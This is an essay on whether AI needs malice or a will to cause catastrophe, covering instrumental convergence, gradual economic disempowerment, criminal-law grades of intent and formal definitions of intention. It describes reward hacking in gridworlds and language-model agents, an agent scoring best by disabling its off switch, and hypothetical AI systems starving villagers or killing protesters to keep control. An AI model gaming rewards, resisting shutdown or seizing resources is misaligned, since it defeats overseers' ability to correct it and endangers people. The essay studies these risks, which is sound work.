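# Must AI have malice or a will of its own to cause harm? Instrumental convergence and economic displacement

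## The question and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing, planning and programming. Researchers, philosophers and investors disagree about whether such a system could cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted, neither the people who built or used it nor the system itself, if it can want anything. If a catastrophe requires a hostile will, people can prevent one by keeping AI out of the wrong hands and not giving it harmful orders, but otherwise those precautions leave much of the danger in place.

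On the directed-harm view, AI does serious harm only when people direct it to, or program harmful goals into it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen defended this view in a 2023 essay, quoted at length in Wladawsky-Berger (2023). He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control, and that it "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals". The philosopher John Searle had reached a similar conclusion in 2014, in a passage reproduced in an Oxford University Press blog post. He granted that a conscious mind could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but denied that computers could set out to do so on their own, because machinery has no beliefs, desires or motivations. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did allow that AI systems have goals. But "We set their goals," he told the journalist Billy Perrigo, and he expected the systems to stay subservient. He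 and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had already argued, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, that AI never had to evolve and so lacks the survival instinct behind the urge to dominate.

Others answer that an AI with a harmless goal could still cause harm. They rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A capable enough system might then take resources that people need to live, for a purpose unrelated to them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, has defended a version of it.

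In the economic-pressure account, AI could cause harm even if every system does what its owner asks. Firms that replace staff with cheaper AI undercut firms that do not, states face similar pressure from rival states, and people could lose their influence over both without anyone intending it. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and their co-authors set out a well-known version in 2025, which they called gradual disempowerment. Andreessen rejects its economic starting point. According to Fortune's 2023 summary of his essay, machines that take over work raise productivity and lower prices, so people have more to spend, and new industries hire those whose old jobs have gone.

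Everyone in this debate accepts that people could deliberately use AI to do terrible things. They disagree about whether that is the only danger.

### The harms at issue

Software already does plenty of unintended harm on a small scale, as when a faulty program crashes a car, and Andreessen and Searle can accept this. The dispute concerns two much larger harms. The first is death on a large scale, up to human extinction. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) describe this as a possible result if AI systems divert the Earth's energy from supporting human life. The second is a permanent loss of human control, in which people may survive, perhaps in comfort, but can no longer change the course of their governments, economies or machines, and cannot regain that ability. A government office run by AI is not an example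 of this if a parliament can still close it.

Defenders of instrumental convergence argue that AI could cause both loss of human control and mass death. The economic-pressure account is first an account of how humans could lose control, and getting from there to mass death requires further steps.

### Models, agents and training by reward

An AI model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what output it produces from text, an image or some other input. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, so a training procedure sets them instead of engineers choosing each one. The procedure runs the model on examples, measures how far the output falls short, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall, repeating this many times. Engineers can therefore know exactly which measure they trained the model on and still be unable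 to say what the finished weights do.

An AI agent is a system that acts in a loop. It receives an observation, chooses an action, observes the result, and chooses again. A chatbot that answers a single question is barely an agent. The same model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to a web browser or a command line and lets it work through a multi-step task.

Developers often train agents by reward, a method called reinforcement learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard formalism, in which an agent in state s takes an action a, and the probability of each possible next state depends on both. A reward function R assigns a number, R(s, a), to each step. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely and the others less likely, so that over many attempts the total, R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …, goes up. The training procedure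 uses the reward to change the agent's behavior, but the agent need not know that the number exists or want it. Training by reward therefore leaves open whether the agent ends up pursuing the reward or something else that happened to go with it.

Optimisation means searching a set of options for the one that scores best on some measure. Training is a search of this kind over possible weights. A trained agent may also optimise while it runs, by comparing plans and picking the one it predicts will score best, as a chess program does. In both cases, the search gives no value to anything the measure leaves out. Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move a box from one point to another. If the measure covers only the box, breaking a vase doesn't lower the score, so the robot will break one without being told to whenever the best-scoring path runs through it.

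### The tomato plants and the bucket

Designers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they use a proxy reward, which is based on something measurable that usually goes with it. To study how proxies fail, Leike and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind built tiny simulated worlds on grids of at most ten cells by ten. In one of them, the agent moves one cell at a time and waters tomato plants by walking onto them. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so a plant neglected for a whole 100-step episode has only about a 5% chance of still being moist at the end (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At each step, the agent's reward is the number of plants that look watered to it. If the agent walks into the cell that holds a bucket, the bucket goes over its head and every plant looks watered.

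The designers wanted the tomatoes watered. They measured this with a separate performance function, R\*, which counts the plants that are actually watered and which the agent never sees. The agent has to keep walking the rows to score well on R\*, but it scores well on its reward function, R, by going to the bucket and staying there while the plants dry.

An agent that does so is misaligned, meaning that it has goals or behaviour that its makers or users did not intend and would not want. Nothing in this environment is malicious, and no programmer wrote an instruction to let the tomatoes die. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket is a cheat and not an ingenious solution, such as turning on a sprinkler. It could not know from the rewards alone, because a sprinkler that kept every plant moist would produce the same rewards.

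The team trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, in each of its worlds. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but both did badly on the hidden score in the worlds where R and R\* differ. A sceptic may call this rigged, since the designers put the bucket there and then judged the agent by a score it had no access to. Leike and colleagues concede that this can look unfair to the agent, but they argue that real projects are similar, because the designers' wishes stay in their heads and an error-free reward function is nearly impossible to write for a task of any complexity.

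Nine years later, Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the same worlds into text and gave them to four language models without training them on the task. In the tomato world, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini's gap is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it looks, because the estimated maximum visible reward is about 55, so the model probably did not spend most of its time under the bucket, and because the prompts never told it what the task was.

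Çağatan and Zhao tested how much the missing instructions mattered in a different world, a boat race in which an agent can earn reward by shuttling back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, which closed a large part of the gap to a near-perfect run's score of 45 or a little more. They put more weight on the remaining shortfall, because a sister model that reasons at length before acting scored 48.42 with no instructions. They also trained smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion weights, directly on the visible reward, and report that this widened the gap between visible and hidden scores. Their explanation is that an already competent model quickly finds a strategy that earns reward and settles on it before trying the one its designers intended.

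### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of drivers. They have many different destinations, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel at some point, so one can predict a fuel stop on a long drive without knowing the destination.

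A system can develop an instrumental goal that nobody gave it. In another of the worlds that Leike and colleagues built, the agent earns 50 points for reaching an exit and loses 1 for every step. Its path crosses a tile that represents an operator's off switch. Half the time, the tile freezes the agent until the 100 steps run out. A button away from the path disables the tile. Suppose the direct path takes 10 steps and the detour to the button adds 5. Without the detour, the agent earns 50 − 10 = 40 in half the episodes and −100 in the other half, an average of −30. With the detour, it earns 50 − 15 = 35 every time. The agent therefore scores best by disabling the off switch first, even though the reward depends only on reaching the exit and the number of steps taken.

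Calling this a goal describes a pattern in the agent's choices. The agent heads for the button because the button helps it reach the exit, and it would stop doing so if the button no longer worked. This pattern does not imply that the agent feels anything, and it can be hard to identify from behavior alone. When Çağatan and Zhao ran the off-switch world, the longer-reasoning Qwen model got a near-maximal hidden score because it left the switch alone. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. It walked straight in, and after the shutdown it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

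### "Not malice but indifference"

The best-known sentence in this debate comes from Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008) and already appears in the August 2006 draft. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," Yudkowsky (2006) wrote, but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else. (Some later quotations have "neither hates you nor loves you".) Quoted alone, the sentence leaves out that Yudkowsky was describing an AI that already had molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, and could rearrange matter throughout the solar system. He argued that this would be fatal unless the AI specifically took into account what the rearrangement would do to people.

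In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues made the contrast with malice explicit in a section of their paper headed "Indifference, Not Malice". They dismissed the idea of a robot rebellion, in which machines come to resent their low status, as science fiction. They thought it more plausible that AI systems might have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive.

Many more people learned of the idea from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answered readers' questions on Reddit in October 2015. A teacher had written that students kept bringing up the *Terminator* films, and that the real danger lay in the unpredictability of complex code. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints Hawking's reply: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." Hawking asked readers to imagine running a hydroelectric project that will flood a valley with an anthill in it. They would flood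 the valley even though they don't hate ants. In other answers, he credited Omohundro with the point that a very intelligent AI would probably seek survival and resources to help it reach whatever goal it had.

Yudkowsky put the claim in economic terms in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. His example was a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. In the version Caplan (2016) printed, the AI does not hate you, but leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, namely the paperclips it could have made from your atoms. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement summarises this as "The issue is not malice, but indifference."

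Hawking's wording and the supplement's differ in meaning, because competence and indifference are separate conditions. The anthill is flooded only if the engineer is able to build the dam and doesn't care enough about the ants to move them. Moreover, showing that malice is unnecessary for harm does not show that AI systems will be indifferent. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement grants that an AI could care deeply about people. Its pessimism depends on a separate claim, that developers using current methods can hardly predict or shape their systems' final goals.

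Neither wording covers the economic-pressure account. Hawking came nearer to it in the same session, when a reader asked about mass unemployment. He replied that if machines produce everything people need, everyone could live in leisure, or most people could end up miserably poor if the machines' owners successfully lobby against sharing the wealth. His answer involves the owners' goals but no AI with a goal of its own.

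## Malice, intention, foresight and indifference

Indifference is only one way to do harm without malice. An agent can also kill people because their deaths are useful to it, or accept their deaths as a side effect of pursuing another goal. The combined actions of many agents can kill people even though none of them chose that result. The claim that AI would need a will of its own to do great harm may be true in one of these cases and false in another.

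### Five ways to starve a village

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an economy in which covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food on it. A much smaller version, with invented numbers, is enough to tell the cases apart.

An AI system has to choose a site for solar panels. Panels on a village's farmland would yield 100 units of electricity, and panels in a nearby desert would yield 90. Fifty people live off the farmland and will starve if panels cover it. The system picks the plan with the highest score, where

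score = E − λD.

E is the electricity, D is the number of deaths, and λ (lambda) is the weight that the system gives to each death.

If λ is negative, deaths raise the score. This is malice, which means wanting another's harm for its own sake. With λ = −1, the farmland scores 100 + 50 = 150. Even if the panels there yielded only 50 units, the farmland would score 50 + 50 = 100 against the desert's 90, so the system would give up electricity to have people die.

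A system can also kill as a means to something else. Suppose that λ is 0 and panels already cover the farmland, but the surviving villagers pull them up at night, which cuts the yield from 100 to 60. The system could block food deliveries to the village, which would take 5 units off its score. The villagers would then die, the yield would return to 100, and the plan would score 95. The system would leave the villagers alone if they stopped pulling up the panels, but it still kills them intentionally, because an agent intends its means as well as its ends.

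A harm is foreseen but not intended if the agent expects it and has no use for it. With λ = 0.1, the system counts fifty deaths as a loss of 5 units and still builds on the farmland, which scores 95 against the desert's 90. With λ = 0.3, the loss would be 15, and it would build in the desert. Giving people some weight protects them only if the weight is large enough compared with what the system stands to gain.

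An indifferent system gives the deaths no weight (λ = 0), so the farmland wins by 100 to 90. It would still win with a yield of 91 or with fifty thousand villagers. The system would build there whether it predicted the deaths or never noticed the village. A system with λ = 1 would also build there if the village were missing from its map, but it would spare the villagers if the map showed the village.

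The system that blocked the food deliveries and the one that built over the fields both have λ = 0. The difference is whether the villagers are in the way. An indifferent agent will kill people on purpose if it is able to and gains by it, though the phrase "not malice but indifference" can make the danger sound like an accident.

In the remaining case, a thousand systems each manage one field for a different owner, and the region can lose 300 fields before anyone starves. Panels pay better than crops, so every system switches. Each may give human life enormous weight and still predict, correctly, that its own field will not decide whether people starve. Software has already produced an unplanned collective result. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes the "flash crash" of 2010, in which stock-trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that took more than $1 trillion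 off the US stock market within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage.

### Grades of guilt in criminal law

Criminal lawyers grade harms by what the person who caused them intended and knew. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American state legislatures, is an influential scheme for doing this. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews twenty-five states whose provisions on guilt follow the code to some extent.

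Under the Code, a person causes a death purposely (or "intentionally", which means the same) if it is their "conscious object" to cause it, and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A negligent person is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware. If a human landowner took the AI system's place, the cases would fit these categories roughly as follows.

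| Case | Nearest grade |
|---|---|
| Malice | Purpose |
| Killing as a means | Purpose |
| Foreseen side effect | Knowledge if death is practically certain, otherwise recklessness |
| Indifference | Knowledge or recklessness if the owner expects deaths, negligence if the owner should have |
| Many agents | No grade for the whole outcome; a court would grade each owner separately |

The Code has no separate grade for malice. It was meant to get legislatures to drop words such as "maliciously", which have no fixed meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. Older murder law requires "malice aforethought", but this is much wider than malice in the ordinary sense. Extreme indifference to human life is enough to imply it, according to vLex's *Murder*. Similarly, the Code's homicide article, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Homicide*, classes a killing as murder if the killer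 acts purposely, knowingly, or with recklessness that shows extreme indifference to the value of human life.

The New York Courts' definition of "depraved indifference" for juries describes a person who creates a grave risk of death without meaning to cause grievous harm, and who "simply does not care whether or not grievous harm will result". That definition would fit Yudkowsky's AI, which neither hates people nor loves them. For a human being who killed in that state of mind, having nothing against the victim would be no defense to a murder charge.

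These grades are much harder to apply to a machine. The Code refers to conscious objects and awareness, so a court would first have to decide whether the machine is conscious. Knowledge might be the easiest grade to adapt. *Culpable Indifference* (Simons, 2014) points out that "knowingly" is shorthand for having a true belief, and a system's confident and correct prediction at least resembles that. The Code also allows for one kind of nonhuman actor, since "person" can include a corporation. A prosecutor can therefore treat a firm as a single actor, but this provision doesn't cover a thousand competing landowners.

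### The terror bomber and the strategic bomber

Philosophers have studied the distinction between means and side effects mostly because of a moral principle called the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the principle holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of something good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The doctrine goes back at least to Thomas Aquinas. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces its best-known modern example to Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett. Michael Bratman later turned their cases of wartime bombing into a matched pair.

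In Bratman's version, Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Terror Bomber attacks the school because the children's deaths will weaken the enemy's will to fight. Both pilots know that the children will die, and both missions do the enemy equal damage. But if the pilots learned that the children had left the area, only Strategic Bomber would still have a reason to fly, so only Terror Bomber intends the deaths. Neither pilot has to hate anyone, and Terror Bomber intends to kill even if he deeply regrets it.

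Whether this difference matters morally as much as the doctrine claims is a separate question. In a passage that The Information Philosopher reprints, Bratman says he is mainly interested in the psychology, not the moral principle. The psychology is also what helps predict an AI system's behavior. If the children move to another school, Terror Bomber will look for the new address, and Strategic Bomber won't. Similarly, people could escape a system that kills them as a side effect by moving out of its way, as long as they have somewhere to go, but a system whose plan requires their deaths would follow them.

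The line between intending harm and foreseeing it is less sharp than the two pilots suggest. Terror Bomber might protest that he intends only to make the enemy believe the children are dead, and that he would be delighted if they got up unharmed after the surrender. With enough ingenuity, almost any killer could make a similar excuse. Delaney describes the general worry in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*. When someone seems to intend a bad effect, closer examination may show that they intend only a neutral effect and merely foresee the bad effect closely connected to it.

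### A definition that a machine could meet

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner expressed the pilots' test mathematically in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). In their model, an agent has beliefs about what causes what, expressed as probabilities, and a utility function that ranks outcomes. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome.

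Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, built on this and repaired a fault in it. Under the earlier definition, an agent could intend an outcome that it had no way to influence, provided that the outcome was the best one possible. In the newer definition, an agent that does a instead of a′ intends an outcome o if a′ would have been just as good for it had a′ been guaranteed to bring about o as well. In symbols, with U for the agent's expected utility,

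U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o fixed as it would be under a).

Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer would pay him anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if something else were going to destroy it.

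The same reasoning applies to the village. The indifferent system gets 100 from the farmland and 90 from the desert. If the fifty people were going to die whichever site it picked, the desert would still be worth only 90 to it, so it doesn't intend their deaths. If the desert were guaranteed to yield 100 units, it would be as good as the farmland, so the system does intend the electricity. The system that blocks food deliveries gets 95 with the blockade and 60 without it. If the villagers were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and the blockade would be pointless, so this system does intend their deaths.

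The malicious system's case needs a refinement. The system gets 150 from the farmland, of which 50 comes from the deaths. The desert would be worth 140 if only the deaths were guaranteed either way, and 100 if only the electricity were. It would reach 150 only if both were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues handle this by allowing an agent to intend several outcomes together, provided that no smaller set of them would have made the alternative as good. Their example is a donor who wants to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, and who would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits.

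This definition covers both malice and killing as a means, because an agent intends both its means and its ends. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether the system would still kill the villagers if their deaths no longer raised its output. The definition also excludes outcomes that are almost certain but unwanted, which lawyers sometimes count as indirectly intended. Someone who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance on it does not intend the passengers' deaths in this narrow sense, though a court would convict him of murder.

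So far the test depends on the agent's beliefs and utility, which nobody can read directly off a neural network, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. An experimenter fixes an outcome in advance and watches how the agent acts. If the agent changes its behaviour, it had intended that outcome. This test requires no knowledge of the agent's goals and no view about what, if anything, goes on inside it.

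They apply the behavioural test to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of each level. Other researchers had trained an agent on these levels and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent still went to the end of the level, so it had not been going there for the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin was in front of it.

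Ward and colleagues then gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the goal of getting a user to say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if they had mentioned an apple. GPT-4 therefore met the behavioural test for intending the user to say "banana", but not for intending the user to say "apple".

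Another of their trials shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Because its behaviour changed when the user already had the knowledge, a mechanical reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. In either case, the extra sentence changed more than the user's knowledge, which was the only outcome the experimenters meant to fix.

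They prove that the behavioural test agrees with the definition based on beliefs only for an agent that makes the best possible choice under every such change and never departs from its default without a strict gain. GPT-4 at most approximates such an agent. The test is also lenient enough for a thermostat to pass, because a thermostat turns the heating off if something else has already warmed the room. The test is therefore most useful for systems that, unlike a thermostat, adapt across many situations as if they were pursuing the same outcome.

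The mathematics doesn't get rid of Terror Bomber's excuse either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death, since the death does nothing to stop the trolley. If a single variable covers both, that person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest that the single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. A defender of the food blockade could likewise claim that the system intended only to leave the villagers too weak to pull up panels.

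### Sorting catastrophes by who intended them

Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI) sorts harms by whether a unified group is accountable for creating the technology and, if so, what that group expected and intended. If there is no such group, the category is "diffusion of responsibility". If there is one, its members may not have expected a major effect on society, as with a laboratory leak, or they may have expected a large effect but no substantial danger. If they anticipated harm without intending it, Critch and Russell call this "willful indifference". Intended harm is weaponisation, by criminals or by states.

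This scheme does not consider the AI's own goals. If a company built the panel-siting system in good faith and the system then starved the villagers to protect its panels, the result would count as "worse than expected", just as it would if the system had overlooked them. "Willful indifference" is also broader than indifference as defined here, because it covers a company that regrets the harm its product does but accepts it for the sake of profit. Critch and Russell chose their questions to show who is accountable and what kind of policy might help, so the questions focus more on the creators than on the AI.

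Accountability is hardest to assign when responsibility is spread across many agents. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure an agent's blameworthiness for an outcome mainly by how much its action raised the probability of that outcome compared with an alternative. They consider fishermen who all overfish until the stock collapses. A fisherman who has good reason to think the others will overfish makes almost no difference, so he bears almost no blame. That may be true of every fisherman, but together they could have saved the stock, so the group's blameworthiness is close to 1, the maximum. The thousand owners of fields are in the same position. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also reduce an agent's blame if the better choice would have required a large sacrifice, so an owner who would go bankrupt by growing food is even less to blame. They find the gap between individual and group blame "disconcerting"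 and leave open how to share the group's blame among its members.

Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy is narrower than *TASRA* in one way, since it covers only "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, and so leaves out extinction through falling birth rates. But it does consider the AI's intentions. If no intent to kill lay behind the omnicide, Critch and Tsimerman classify it as unintentional. Otherwise, they classify it by whether states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself had the intent. A scenario that fits several categories goes in the earliest.

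Critch and Tsimerman illustrate the unintentional kind with the farmland scenario. In it, by around 2030, robots have legal rights, hold office and do nearly all the paid work, while humans have become a poor minority with little say. Region by region, panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farms, pollution that is harmless to machines builds up, and most people starve. They present this as a future in which nobody involved aims to kill humans.

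That is a fair description of most of the deaths. But some of the humans turn to violent protest to regain control of the political system, and the machines kill them off "as pests". A farmer who poisons rats need not hate them, but he intends them to die, and he would put the poison away if they were already dead. Similarly, the machines kill the protesters to stop them taking back control, and would have had no reason to attack if those protesters had already been dead. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the machines intended those deaths.

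Saying that the machines kill only humans who attack them would not help, because under the *Model Penal Code* a conditional purpose generally still counts as a purpose. Terror Bomber's excuse is available, since it might have been enough for the protesters to go home. That excuse would be convincing if the machines had used tear gas that unexpectedly turned out to be deadly, but it is much less convincing when they stop the protest by killing people.

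In a footnote, Critch and Tsimerman borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent: if somebody means to kill only some people and nearly everyone dies as a result, the omnicide counts as intentional. These killings therefore make the whole catastrophe intentional only if they helped to cause the famine. If the protests could have saved the farms, then killing the protesters did help to cause it, and the scenario belongs under intentional killing by AI. If the protests were hopeless, everyone else would have starved anyway. The second reading is closer to the story, in which the humans have no political power and the robots greatly outnumber them. On that reading, the famine can still be classed as unintentional, although the protesters were killed intentionally.

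Critch and Tsimerman's scenario for intentional killing by AI has the opposite difficulty. It ends with AI rulers who no longer need people and harvest living things, including the last humans, for building material and fuel. Strictly applied, the test of Ward and colleagues does not count these deaths as intended, because the rulers would still have collected the bodies if the people had already been dead. Yudkowsky describes a similar AI, which has a use for the atoms people are made of. Yet hardly anyone would call the killing unintended, since dismantling a living person is almost the same act as killing them. One catastrophe can include several kinds of deaths, so it is often clearer to ask about intent for each group of victims than for the event as a whole.

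### Three meanings of "will"

None of the deaths in either scenario requires malice, but the killing of the protesters does require something like a purpose. A sceptic may object that machines cannot have one. Whether they can depends on what having a will of one's own involves.

In the most demanding sense, it involves conscious desire, which Searle denies that computers have. Whether a machine could have such desire matters a great deal for whether it could deserve blame, but much less to the villagers, because a system without feelings could still calculate that a food blockade would raise its score from 60 to 95.

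A will could instead be a stable goal that an agent keeps as circumstances change and that organises its actions over a long period. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses roughly this sense. It argues that the law should penalise AI agents themselves, because a competent agent will avoid conduct that sets back its goals whether or not it is conscious. Some legal scholars disagree. Ryan Calo, whom the paper cites, wrote in 2015 that little is gained by pretending that robots have anything like intent.

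A stable goal also needs something lasting to hold it, and Arbel and colleagues treat this as a serious problem. Software agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, and a group of them may share one goal or have several that conflict. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI agents, which would hold the money and computing power those agents need. They expect that the agents in charge would share control only with agents that had the same goals, and that badly organised companies would go bankrupt, until most of the surviving companies pursued consistent goals. No such companies exist yet, but if the prediction is right, competition could lead to AI systems with lasting goals even if no engineer had set out to build them.

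In the weakest sense, a system has a will if the best way to predict its behaviour is to suppose that it has a goal. Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. People usually talk about chess programs this way, and Ward and colleagues' behavioural test is a stricter version of the approach. GPT-4 had a will in this sense while it was steering a user towards the word "banana", but the goal came from a prompt, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it outlasted the conversation. To block a village's food, a system needs a goal that lasts about as long as the blockade. Taking over farmland across the world would take years, so the system would need either a goal that lasted that long or people or other systems that kept giving it the same goal.

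## The view that harm needs a will or a person behind it

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) claims that AI is not alive, so it wants nothing. He says it did not go through billions of years of evolution, as animals did, so it never acquired their readiness to fight for survival. He also says that people build, own, use and control AI, which suggests that any danger would have to come from them.

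These claims are independent. A machine might have desires but no interest in power, and another might kill people without having any desires or being told to kill them.

### Machines without desires

John Searle made the most careful case that computers are harmless by themselves because they want nothing. It appeared in 2014 in The New York Review of Books, in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and another book. In outline, he argued:

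1. A computer can set out to destroy people only if it has real beliefs and desires.
2. Only a conscious being has real beliefs and desires.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So computers cannot set out to destroy people.
5. So there is no real danger that computers will destroy people by themselves.

Searle had argued since 1980 that running a program cannot make a computer conscious, with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to pass out in reply to those that come in. People outside take him for a fluent speaker, but he doesn't understand the symbols. Searle thinks a computer running a program is in the same position.

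Searle's 2014 review also contrasts a person adding 2 and 2 with a pocket calculator, in a passage that New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes at length. The person's addition happens whatever anyone else thinks about it, while the calculator goes through electrical states that count as addition only because people interpret them that way. Searle took the same view of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing chess, but Deep Blue was conscious of nothing, so in Searle's view it did not literally play.

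Searle allowed that an artificial brain might be conscious if it duplicated the causal powers of a real one, just as an artificial heart pumps blood without containing any muscle. A computer model of a heart doesn't pump blood, and he thought a computer model of a brain would likewise only simulate consciousness.

The comparison with the heart works less well for planning. A computer model of a chess player produces actual chess moves, which can be good enough to beat a champion. If a program calculates that closing a valve will advance its goal, and it controls the valve, the valve will close whether or not the program was really thinking.

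In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström bases this reply on Searle's concession that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate everything a brain does outwardly. Such a program would contain structures that function like desires. Häggström calls them z-desires, after the zombies of philosophy, which behave like people but have no inner life. He thinks chess programs already have them. A program that adjusts how it scores positions by playing many fast games against itself may come to give a high score to positions with both rooks on the c-file. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Häggström asks why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in the same way.

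The chess example shows that a machine can acquire a subgoal that nobody gave it, whether or not it has real desires. It does not show that a paperclip maximiser would acquire this particular subgoal, or that it would succeed. A chess program has all the rules and can play as many practice games as it needs, whereas a machine that acted against humanity would get few chances to practise.

Computers could be dangerous even if they cannot set out to destroy people. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital. In 2012, defective code in the firm's algorithms made millions of trading decisions in forty-five minutes and cost it $440 million. That is far from a catastrophe for humanity, but the loss can be explained without supposing that the algorithms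 wanted anything.

Bostrom's argument did not rely on machine consciousness. MIRI points out that in a footnote in *Superintelligence*, he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine would have "true intentionality" and treats the question as irrelevant to the book's concerns. Stuart Russell similarly told sceptics that he was worried about machines' ability to make high-quality decisions, not about "spooky emergent consciousness". MIRI asks readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush them. They would want to know how good Deep Blue was at achieving its goals, and would hardly care whether it met a philosopher's definition of a chess player.

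The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argues in *Robot says* that computers will not take over because they cannot have needs, cravings or desires. But Yudkowsky's argument also begins with a machine that doesn't care about people. Boden would be right about a machine that gave no weight to any outcome, because it would have no reason to do anything. A system that always picks the highest-scoring plan, however, may act while giving no weight to people. Conscious Entities, a blog about the philosophy of mind, similarly objects that Boden may not have engaged enough with the possibility that robots could get out of control without having human motives.

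A more recent objection is that consciousness matters for predicting what a machine will do. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, from November 2026, criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for treating whether Stockfish, a leading chess program, "wants" to win as a matter of definition. The objection would be serious if only conscious beings were capable of some dangerous kind of behaviour. Stockfish never pursues anything beyond the chessboard, and perhaps a machine would need consciousness to carry a goal from one situation to another. But people do this routinely, so Searle cannot say that it requires consciousness without withdrawing his concession that a machine could duplicate people's outward behaviour without being conscious.

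Andreessen's version is simpler than Searle's. He says that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But a chess program, unlike a toaster, compares plans and chooses one, and it isn't alive either. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, noticed that Andreessen also promises every child an AI tutor with infinite patience and compassion. Andreessen could answer that he only means the tutor will behave compassionately, but then an AI could also behave ruthlessly without feeling anything.

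His argument is stronger when he asks those who fear AI for a testable hypothesis and a way to tell when danger is close. Both requests are fair, but they are easier to meet for a machine's behaviour than for the question of whether it is alive. For example, researchers can move the coin in a video game and see whether the agent follows it.

If Searle is right, no computer can be malicious, but one could still starve a village with a food blockade.

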